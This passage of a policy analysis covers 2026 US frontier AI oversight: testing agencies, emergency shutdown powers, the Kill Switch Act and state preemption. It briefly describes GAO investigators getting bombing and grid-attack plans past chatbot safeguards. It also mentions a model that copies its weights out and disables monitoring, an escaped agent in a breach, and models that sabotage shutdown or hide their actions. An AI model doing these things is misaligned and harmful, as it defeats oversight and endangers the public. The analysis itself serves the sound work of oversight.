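The reviews are narrower than CAISI's agreements because they cover only hacking. A model could be excellent at designing pathogens and never become a covered frontier model. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The order also doesn't require the version officials test to match the one the company releases, even though developers often keep adjusting a model until launch.

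CAISI has only an indirect role in the order, under which the lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft had them consult the NIST director directly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Many regulators both write and apply standards, but the standards are usually public and companies can challenge the decisions. This threshold is secret, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria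 for trusted partners, which seems necessary in any case, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and officials could grant it as a favor.

### What has happened since June

CAISI had largely gone silent within days of the signing. Administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the decision to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 26 June, Sen. Ted Budd (R-N.C.) asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. He argued in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that CAISI's reports help American researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

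The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it had asked companies to review it. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it has affected any model's release.

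CAISI's pause in publishing its research continued after the work given as the reason for it had ended. In November the Associated Press reported that the office had still not resumed publishing. It also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. It could also make it easier for political staff to soften a finding that embarrassed a favored company.

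Some of CAISI's work has still reached the public through a partner. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST has a separate project, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses unpublished data to grade models in selected areas. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch in July.

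The White House has meanwhile begun relying on companies to check themselves. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to monitor them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord adds no government tests. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The companies will choose the auditors, as they would choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

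In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as an ordinary customer might. It randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four showed some resistance, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. Experts GAO consulted said the explosives would have detonated, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

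GAO acknowledged that one trial per chatbot is too few to rank them. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, so it is hard to know how much of each plan depended on the chatbot. The tests do show that the government can check a released product without the company's help or knowledge. But the government cannot test an unreleased model this way, and the results show only what got past the safeguards on a particular day, not everything the model can do.

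### Proposals for mandatory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing program. Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) included a similar program in the broad AI bill she drafted in March 2026.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to take part in testing, but their models wouldn't have to pass. A company could learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway, though the government would know and could warn others. The ban on deployment also wouldn't have stopped the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The department would have only 90 days to hire testers and build systems secure enough for some of the world's most valuable software. If the program opened late, companies might not know whether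 they could lawfully release their models.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a milder change, writing CAISI into law. It would give the office $100 million a year, ten times its present budget and more than UK AISI's budget of about $80 million, by the Associated Press's comparison. A statute would also make it harder for an administration to close the office or change its mission. The FRONTIER Act replaced this plan with its new Under Secretary, and Trahan's November revision calls for an Office of AI Security.

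### Which agency should do it

The NSA knows more about hacking than any other candidate and is used to protecting secrets. But as an intelligence agency, it has its own interest in powerful hacking tools and rarely explains its decisions. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has classified facilities, very large computers and scientists who can recognize a dangerous answer. It has much less experience with commercial software, and its program would be new.

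CAISI already has test methods, as well as agreements and working relationships with the developers. Its weaknesses are a shortage of money and staff, and a parent department whose job is to promote American business. NIST describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that fits awkwardly with telling a company that its product is unsafe.

Funding is the easiest of these problems to fix. It would make sense to leave CAISI in charge of testing, fund it at the level in the June draft, and let the NSA and the Energy Department handle the classified parts, as they already can through the TRAINS Taskforce. Congress should keep promoting American AI out of CAISI's mandate. A second testing body would take years to build and would compete with CAISI for the same few experts.

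### Voluntary or mandatory testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it already works to some extent. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without a statute, and it can change a test as soon as the technology changes. Companies that want to cooperate will also help testers elicit a model's full capabilities, which greatly affects scores. A company that resents a legal duty might provide only the required access, so a mandatory test could reveal less than a voluntary one.

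But because testing is voluntary, companies can refuse it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company, even though it is far better funded than CAISI. Developers can also show the government a model that is ready for sale without disclosing a stronger one that they use internally.

CAISI also has a reason to avoid harsh reports on American models, because it depends on developers' permission to test them. If it published a damning report, the developer could withhold its next model. DeepSeek has no such leverage, since CAISI can download its models. The Action Plan's instructions are enough to explain why CAISI's detailed reports cover Chinese models, but this incentive would also encourage that focus.

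Mandatory testing would not remove political pressure and could make it worse, because an official who can hold up a release has more power to punish a company than one who can only ask to see its model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. It cites a federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, issued about a week after the June order. A testing law would need fixed time limits and published criteria to keep officials from treating companies differently.

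A mandatory program would also need a duty to publish. No statute required CAISI to report anything, so the White House could silence it with an instruction, and a mandatory program without such a duty would be just as easy to silence. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network would help the next attacker, but that is not a reason to withhold the scores. CAISI published its PortBench results while keeping the test private, and GAO described its findings while withholding the prompts. A classified hacking benchmark could likewise have a public summary of how each model did and a secret annex for the details.

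On balance, Congress should require access and leave the tests flexible. Large developers would have to give CAISI each new frontier model, in a version without safeguards, for 30 days before release or extensive internal use. CAISI would choose the tests and publish a summary. Companies that wanted to cooperate more closely could still do so. Much of the 30 days could overlap with the developer's own final checks, so the delay would usually be shorter than a month. That is a short delay for a product that takes many months to build, and it would apply equally to competitors who now gain a little time by refusing access.

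## Federal power to restrict or halt a model

The federal government has already taken frontier models offline, using a law that nobody wrote for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut everyone off. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

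Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified this. He objects that officials were caught by surprise, improvised with powers of doubtful legality, and gave the company no due process. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give officials a procedure to follow.

### The emergency order, day by day

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model by any frontier developer. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". This definition is looser than it sounds, because a risk could be "present" today even if the disaster itself were years away. A judge would probably insist on some urgency, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be near.

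An order can be narrow, such as one that disables a single feature, limits a model to vetted customers or lets it run only with a particular safeguard. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue with only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice before the order, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary issues the order first and promptly afterward gives the developer a chance to fix the problem. The table shows the slowest route.

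| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy, if the Secretary issued the order on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
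| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order can end before day 45 if the developer requests a hearing. It then lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the request or on day 45, whichever comes first. If a developer applied on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 31, the order would lapse on day 38 unless a final order came first. Delaying the decision wouldn't help the Secretary, who can't issue a final order until the request is decided. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

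A final order requires a written finding and the facts behind it. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million, which a company earning $20 billion a year could afford. Its executives might worry more about prison, because anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, would face up to ten years.

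### Six weeks without a judge

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and picks the hearing officer if there is one. The Under Secretary for AI Security, who should understand the evidence better, has only a right to be consulted.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary could therefore hold up a product launch for 45 days on thin evidence, then let the order lapse without any court reviewing it under the bill's ordinary procedure. Forty-five days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model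 over safety concerns*.

The exception for constitutional claims may not help much. It covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a company that accepts the law but argues that a particular order punished it for criticizing the president. Judges might still hear such a case, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

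After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and not merely because the judge sees the danger differently.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would subject emergency powers to prompt judicial review. This design is better because a judge could examine a provisional order within two weeks, in closed session if necessary, and a bad order would end about a month sooner. The public would be just as safe because the order would stay in force during the review.

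### The only route for federal officials

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Restrictions imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block them.

Developers have reason to want this clause because, if the government cut off a model on this ground again, it would have to give reasons, hold a hearing on request and accept an end date. Safety advocates might want it too, because an order based on a clear statute is more likely to survive in court than one based on stretched export rules. The clause would cause little delay in a real emergency, since the Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately and the President could press for one.

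Safety advocates might fear a Secretary who refuses to act. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The National Security Agency or Homeland Security could have alarming evidence but no power of its own to act on it. The clause also fits badly with the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as written, companies could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order whenever the government justified it by citing an imminent catastrophe.

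The protection might be weaker for developers than it appears, because it depends on the government's reasons for acting. If the Commerce Department cited espionage or export policy without mentioning catastrophe, the company would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Every other federal power would also remain available for dangers too small to count as catastrophic, so officials could face fewer procedural limits when responding to smaller dangers than to larger ones.

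### What evidence could arrive in time

The Secretary might learn of a danger from a verifier's referral, an incident report, a government test or an employee's tip. Loss of control is probably the easiest danger to prove. Engineers may be able to confirm from logs within hours that a model copied its weights to an outside server and switched off its monitoring. The Secretary would still need evidence about the escaped model's abilities to show that it could cause a catastrophe.

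It is harder to decide when the risk of misuse justifies an order. A test might show that a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen and that a simple trick gets past its safeguards, but it can't show that anyone is about to try. If the Secretary had to wait for a known plot, most orders would come too late. Allowing orders based on dangerous ability and a broken safeguard would let the Secretary act in time, but might give grounds to restrict several companies' models at once. This broader reading seems right as long as the order only requires the company to repair the safeguard before restoring access, while a total shutdown should require more evidence.

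If the Secretary has published test methods relevant to the danger, a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. This rewards the department for not publishing methods, since it then has no assessment to prepare. The concern is practical because CAISI has been silent since June.

The bill's deadlines leave enough time to repeat a test if the government already has the model. But section 8 doesn't require the developer to hand over the model, and it gives the Secretary no subpoena power. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and sworn testimony. Adding the same power to section 8 would probably improve its orders more than any change to the deadlines.

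### Derived models, released weights and models abroad

An order also applies to versions of the model that the developer makes by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, however little computing the training takes, so a company couldn't escape an order by distilling the model into a smaller one. The rule could also delay a company's next flagship model if the restricted model had written much of the training data.

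An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a rival that had independently trained on the model's answers, or strangers who had downloaded its weights. The Secretary could make the developer take the files down, and could perhaps stop a website from distributing them on the developer's behalf. Existing copies would keep working, so for an open-weight model the power is useful mainly before release.

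The order binds the company, so hosting an American company's model on servers in Ireland makes little difference. A Chinese developer could also receive an order if it operated in American commerce. Its American affiliates and any partner that knowingly helped it evade the order would then risk the penalties, but the model would keep running in China.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

An emergency order works only if the company can carry it out. The Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

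Homeland Security would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. If a hospital depends on a model for scheduling and records, turning it off overnight could hurt patients. Section 8 doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to consider this.

Under the bill's emergency power, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown only after determining that an incident "has occurred". An incident would qualify if a model sabotaged its own shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if nobody was hurt. It might not qualify if a user tricked a model into explaining how to make a pathogen. Like the bill's reporting duty, this power would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Section 8 extends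 to internal use, but the Secretary would have needed evidence that the escaped agent posed a catastrophic risk.

Companies would get to court faster than under section 8. They would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and if it did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. They could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final order. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order. Defying one could cost $20 million a day, but the bill has no prison terms.

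### Other proposals for stopping a model

Neither bill does much about a company whose safeguards are inadequate but whose model doesn't yet pose an emergency. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would add corrective orders, which could require such a company to fix its safeguards. Until she publishes the bill's text, it is hard to tell how fast a company would have to comply or what penalty it would face for refusing. The SAFE AI Act outline also includes emergency powers, but without bill text, no one can tell how long an order could last or when a judge would first review it.

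OpenAI's framework would require developers to submit models to CAISI for testing before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. Bullock considers the draft's shutdown power weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. In remarks that appear in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he allows that the weaker power might make sense to people who don't trust the executive branch, since a president who disliked one AI company could abuse the stronger one. Zvi thinks Anthropic is protecting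 itself at the expense of safety.

Both concerns are reasonable. Judges can act within hours when they have to, but one who had never seen a model evaluation might hesitate when speed matters most. Letting the Secretary act first and having a judge review the decision soon after would address most of Bullock's concern without that delay.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Role of the courts |
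|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | After a covered incident | Review on petition within 60 days |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Companies could challenge the decision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Approval before any suspension |
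| Amodei's November principles | Federal authority | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | Clear procedures, with details left open |

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes well beyond his company's October draft. He would require outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. An authority could block any of these steps if a model posed an unacceptable risk or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The authority would not have to wait for an emergency, which matters a great deal for training because it is hard to prove that an unfinished model is about to cause a disaster.

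His most unusual idea is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The agency in charge could extend the wait. Work on the successor could continue in the meantime with the older model's help, so the delay would be shorter than the wait:

T = F + W × (1 − F/S)

T is the total time needed to build the successor, W is the wait, S is the time the build would take with only the older model's help, and F is the time it would take with the new model's help from the start. The formula assumes that W is no longer than S.

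Suppose the work takes 120 days with the older model and 60 with the new one. If researchers must wait 90 days for the new model and use the older one in the meantime, the work takes 105 days, a delay of 45 days. If the new model could finish the work in 12 days, the same wait raises the total to 93, a delay of 81 days. The rule therefore delays research more when AI speeds it up more, which is also when people most need time to study the new model.

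Enforcing it would be difficult. Regulators would have to define "much stronger", and a company might release a series of models that each stayed just under the threshold. They would also have to distinguish work on the successor from the rest of a company's programming, and evaluators inside the company would be useful for this. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security research. The exception makes sense, but a method for training a better-behaved model can also produce a more capable one.

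### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, had attacked Amodei's ideas before the November essay. In August he called a proposed regulator that would test and approve models a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted "pure regulatory capture" and said China would win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In a September post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down at any time and accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability.

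Amodei's November essay answers part of this. Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a law, but Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He has a point, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they had followed the rules.

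The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against some of these rules than others. A rich company can absorb the cost of audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can. The waiting period would mostly hurt the leaders, because they are the ones building much stronger models. Anthropic's October draft is harder to defend against the charge, since it would require the government to get a court order before stopping Anthropic.

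Sacks's point about China is more serious. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and two 45-day delays a year would use up three months of that lead. He wants to keep export controls on chips and seek a safety agreement with China, but neither is certain to make up the lost time. Whether the delays are worth it depends on whether people would learn enough about the new model in those weeks to prevent a disaster. Congress could start with the shorter delay and require evaluators to publish what they find.

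Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Rep. Greg Casar responded by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

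## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress first tried to override state AI laws in 2025, with a proposal that would have removed state rules without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The 2026 bills would add federal rules, so the debate is now about how much power states should give up in exchange. No attempt has voided a state law. Congress rejected two, the White House has acted without a statute, and the rest are drafts or pending bills.

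### The moratorium and the defense bill

President Trump's main tax and spending bill of 2025 originally contained a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) points out that the clause would have blocked every state AI law, including future ones, rather than only those that conflicted with federal law, and would have provided no federal oversight to replace them.

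Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the House and Senate versions would both affect much more than frontier safety bills. For example, a state might also have lost its rules on software that screens job applicants, because such software is an automated decision system. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

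### What an executive order can do

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program that was not needed for building networks.

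The order can't void a state law by itself. The Constitution ranks only itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, who have only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote within days of the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

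The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks an existing rule. Mondaq describes two arguments the task force could use against New York's RAISE Act. One relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily, even if Congress hasn't legislated on the subject. Companies don't build a separate model for each state, so New York's rules in effect dictate how a developer manages its model everywhere.

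This argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. California treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, as New York does with AI developers.

The other argument is that making a company publish a safety framework is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date someone stole a model's weights. A framework explaining how a company weighs catastrophic risk is closer to opinion, so a law requiring one is easier to challenge. But the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so if the argument defeated New York's framework requirement, it would probably defeat the FRONTIER Act's too.

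The threat to broadband money has its own legal problem. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and a state could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition of this one. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Utah, Colorado and the FTC

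The administration had more success with a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, plus a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors might use. The bill would also have set a 15-day deadline for incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

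Fiefia's AI bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring the bill back next year.

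The White House's legislative framework of 20 March has no legal force either, since it only recommends that Congress act. According to Just Security, the administration wants to displace reporting duties for frontier developers, potential liability for catastrophic harm, and laws like Colorado's that single out "high-risk" AI systems. Ordinary negligence, product liability and discrimination law would survive as long as states did not amend it to target AI. Just Security objects that these general laws may not fit risks specific to AI. A negligence suit, for instance, usually comes after somebody has suffered harm, while a frontier safety law is supposed to apply before harm occurs.

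Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the main test of the administration's legal theories. The act mainly concerned algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies on notices to consumers, on 14 May. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have contributed to the rewrite, but the act had critics in Colorado long before they were filed.

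Seven weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement setting out its view that federal rules can already override laws like Colorado's. A federal regulation can displace state law if a statute authorizes it, but a policy statement is only an agency's opinion of what the law already means, and judges don't have to follow it. The commission's theory also seems a poor fit for frontier safety laws, because its main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and a developer doesn't deceive anyone by telling California about a stolen model.

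### The June draft

Only Congress can settle the preemption question quickly, and its first serious proposal was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 121 would have barred states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The bar would not have covered laws of general application, common-law remedies or rules about what happens once a model is deployed.

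It is hard to tell where development ends. Bullock expects judges to look more at what a state law does than at its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, another Supreme Court case about California pork. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead, and the Court held that the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. The companies in the 2023 pork case had no such statute to rely on and lost, which is a large part of why AI companies want Congress to pass a preemption clause.

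On Bullock's reading, the draft would have ended much more than the three frontier safety laws. It would also have ended Colorado's new act and Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have affected child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, because some companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. According to Saxena, Trahan's office itself listed California's law on training-data summaries and parts of the state's law on watermarking AI content among the laws affected.

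Bullock preferred the draft's federal safety rules to those in any earlier proposal, but concluded that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He was most concerned that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill gave up the test based on development and listed three subjects instead. Under section 9 of the bill before the U.S. Congress, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of them:

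- Transparency covers what a developer discloses about its handling of catastrophic risk, its test results, and any characteristics of a model that relate to that risk.
- Auditing and verification covers outside assessment of the developer's risk management. It includes any duty to obtain a certificate, registration or other approval, or to give assessors access to a model.
- Incident reporting covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

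The list on incidents is broader than the other two. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, which limits the clauses on transparency and auditing. But the clause on incidents covers any "AI model" and includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation", without mentioning catastrophe. The bill's definition of an AI developer also covers any company that builds or owns a model, however small.

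Section 9 could block a state from requiring the maker of a medical AI model to report failures that endangered patients, even if the model were a thousand times too small to be a frontier model and its maker had no duties to the federal government. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of this when the bill came out and blamed "drafting issues". Adding the words "frontier model" to the incident clause would fix it.

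Four exceptions would still let states apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. Under these rules, Utah's HB 286 would keep its child protection plan but lose its safety plan and incident reports. Its whistleblower provision would probably survive too, since section 9 covers reports and disclosures by a developer, and an engineer who goes to the authorities is not the developer.

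The purchasing exception could be powerful. A state that buys thousands of chatbot licenses could write a safety framework or a reporting deadline into the contract, and any developer that wanted the business would have to agree.

The clause also doesn't cover direct limits on models. A state could not make a developer publish its plan for preventing bioweapon misuse, but it might be able to forbid the release of a model that lacks a particular safeguard. A developer would answer that one exception protects state rules on AI use only if they place no release obligations on developers. But that condition limits only the exception, and the ban itself covers only the three subjects. If judges agreed, the bill would block the mildest kind of state rule and permit a much harsher one, which the sponsors can't have wanted.

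The introduced bill has no expiry date for any of this, so states would lose these powers until Congress changed the law. Some coverage gives an expiry date, probably by confusing the bill with the June draft. For example, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that on 1 December Fiefia criticized a "three-year preemption provision" in the bill.

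### What counts as a "new" obligation

The bill doesn't define "new", so its effect on the three existing state frontier AI laws is unclear. If "new" refers to time, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing laws but could not strengthen them. If it refers to content, the bill would preempt state obligations only where they go beyond federal ones. Illinois could then no longer require an audit of compliance with its whole act, because the federal audit covers only the developer's framework. California's 15-day incident deadline might survive, since a company that meets the federal 72-hour deadline would only have to send California a copy of its federal report.

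Judges might also treat the word as adding nothing, in which case every state obligation in the three subjects would be preempted. The sponsors seem to have intended something close to this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is meant to preempt. The bill also bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws.

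California's lawyers could reasonably reply that the June draft explicitly barred states from keeping existing laws in effect, and that the July bill dropped those words. Judges usually try to read a statute so that no word is redundant, and "new" would be redundant if old obligations fell as well. Many judges also give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office. The dispute could take years, during which companies wouldn't know which rules to follow. Congress could prevent it by deleting "new" or attaching a date to it.

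If the existing state laws were preempted, they would end too early. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, preemption would start immediately, long before independent verifiers were ready. Safety frameworks raise a smaller version of the same problem. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish one under federal law, so for up to a year no law might require them to have one. A better clause would end each state duty on the day the matching federal duty began.

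### A 24-hour reporting rule under each design

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report every safety incident to its attorney general within 24 hours.

| Design | Does the state rule survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | No | The state could not enforce any law regulating AI models until 2035 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Yes, unless a court strikes it down | The Justice Department could sue, and the state could lose broadband money |
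| March framework | Yes | It only makes recommendations to Congress |
| FTC policy statement | Yes, unless a court finds a conflict | The statement doesn't bind judges |
| June draft | In part | The bar covers development but not activities after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | No, if the state adopts the rule after enactment; unclear if it already has the rule | The meaning of "new" is uncertain |
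| Trahan's revision | Yes, most likely | 24 hours is stricter than the federal 72 |

Under the June draft, the state could probably demand its report if a model already on sale went out of control, because the incident happened after deployment, but probably not if an unreleased model did so in a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so the draft would have blocked the state's reporting rule in the kind of case that alarmed Congress.

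Under the FRONTIER Act, a state that already had the rule could keep it only if "new" refers to when a rule was adopted. If "new" refers to what a rule requires, the state would lose the rule because it is stricter than the federal one. The practical loss would be modest, because the state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. The state would get the same information up to two days later, and it could set a shorter deadline in the contract for any model it buys.

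### Who decides which law is more protective

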